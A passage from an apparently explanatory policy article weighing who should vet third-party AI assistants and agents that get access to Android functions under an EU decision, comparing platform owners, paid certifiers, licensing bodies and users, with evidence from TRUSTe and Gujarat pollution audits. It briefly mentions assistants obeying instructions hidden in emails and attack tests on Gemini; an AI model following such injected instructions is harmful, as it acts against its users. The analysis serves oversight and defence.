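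The act improves on the Commission's scheme in that Google wouldn't write the standard. But it covers digital products in general, and an assistant could meet good general standards, with timely security updates and no known flaws, and still follow instructions hidden in an email. The act's main requirements are due to apply only from December 2027, four months after Google has to open the functions.

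EPICENTER also complained that the Commission's plan had no way to revise access as assistants turn into agents that act without continuous supervision. The final decision partly addresses this by letting Google suspend an assistant and a certifier reject one. But the list of restricted functions is fixed, so if access to ambient data turns out to be dangerous, restricting it will require reopening the decision.

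### Who should do the vetting?

The possible judges discussed so far are the owner, an independent certifier and the user. The state could also issue licences itself, as China does for generative AI.

| Who decides | Conflict of interest | Speed | Cost to a small developer | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's owner | Strong where it has its own assistant | Days for ordinary apps, and it can suspend at once | Low fees, but a refusal can end the business | The owner, mostly through its reputation |
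| An independent certifier | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Up to four weeks under the EU scheme | Possibly high, for tests and paperwork | Unclear unless the terms specify it |
| A public licensing body | Little commercial, but some political | Probably slowest | Depends on the fee and the paperwork | The public body, through courts and politics |
| The user alone | None, but the app's maker may word the request | Immediate | None | The user |

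Apple's strongest argument for vetting by the platform's owner is about liability. If an outside body approves a harmful app, it isn't clear whether the certifier, the developer or the platform is responsible, whereas iPhone customers know to blame Apple. But a company can be blamed without accepting liability. Google, for example, holds its customers responsible for whatever Gemini does during a task. An owner that accepts no liability for its own agent offers little accountability for other developers' agents.

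Licensing avoids the commercial conflict but makes the political one worse. China has already used its licensing rule to remove unlicensed chatbots from Apple's app store there, and a European licence would let governments remove apps directly instead of having to ask companies to do it. A licensing body would also need a standard, and Kleidermacher and Liderman note that the European standard for AI security published in December 2025 is too general to deal with the risks of agents.

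An independent certifier could vet agents instead of the platform's owner, but independence from the platform doesn't guarantee a good check. In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a private certifier that the websites paid. Using a security company's ratings, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Operators with something to hide wanted the seal most, and TRUSTe wasn't strict enough to keep them out. The US Federal Trade Commission later found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it advertised.

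Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles when the true figure was 59%. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and those factories cut their pollution. Agents are harder to measure than chimney emissions, but the incentives in vetting them are much the same.

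Under the EU scheme, a developer that could choose its certifier would have a reason to look for a lenient one. Suppose each certifier wrongly approves a dangerous agent 5% of the time. A developer that could try five certifiers would have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of getting such an agent approved by at least one. Assigning certifiers at random and showing each refusal to the other certifiers would remove most of that advantage.

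Paying from a common fund would also help with cost. If certification cost a hypothetical €50,000 a year, a company with ten million users would pay half a cent per user, and one with 5,000 users would pay €10 per user. Google must provide free access to the functions, but outside certifiers don't have to work for free. A fund that charged companies in proportion to their number of users would keep small developers in the market.

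Google would still need a role. It sees attacks across millions of phones before any certifier does, and it can switch off an agent within minutes. It could keep the power to suspend an agent for a short, fixed period, after which a body it hadn't appointed would have to confirm or lift the suspension.

Whether Gemini has to pass the same tests may matter more than any of this. The April draft would have applied any verification to Google as well, but the Commission describes the final scheme only as a check on third parties. Apple calls equal treatment a false equivalence because a system component that its maker audits continuously isn't like an app from an unknown developer. That is a good reason not to ask Google for proof of its reputation, but not to skip the attack tests, since Gemini reads the same emails and web pages as its rivals. Google (2026) states, in an annex to the promises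 it made to Britain's competition regulator, that Google Play reviews Google's apps by the same standards as everyone else's. If an independent certifier ran the same 1,000 attacks on Gemini and published the result, Google would have to meet any pass mark it set for its competitors.
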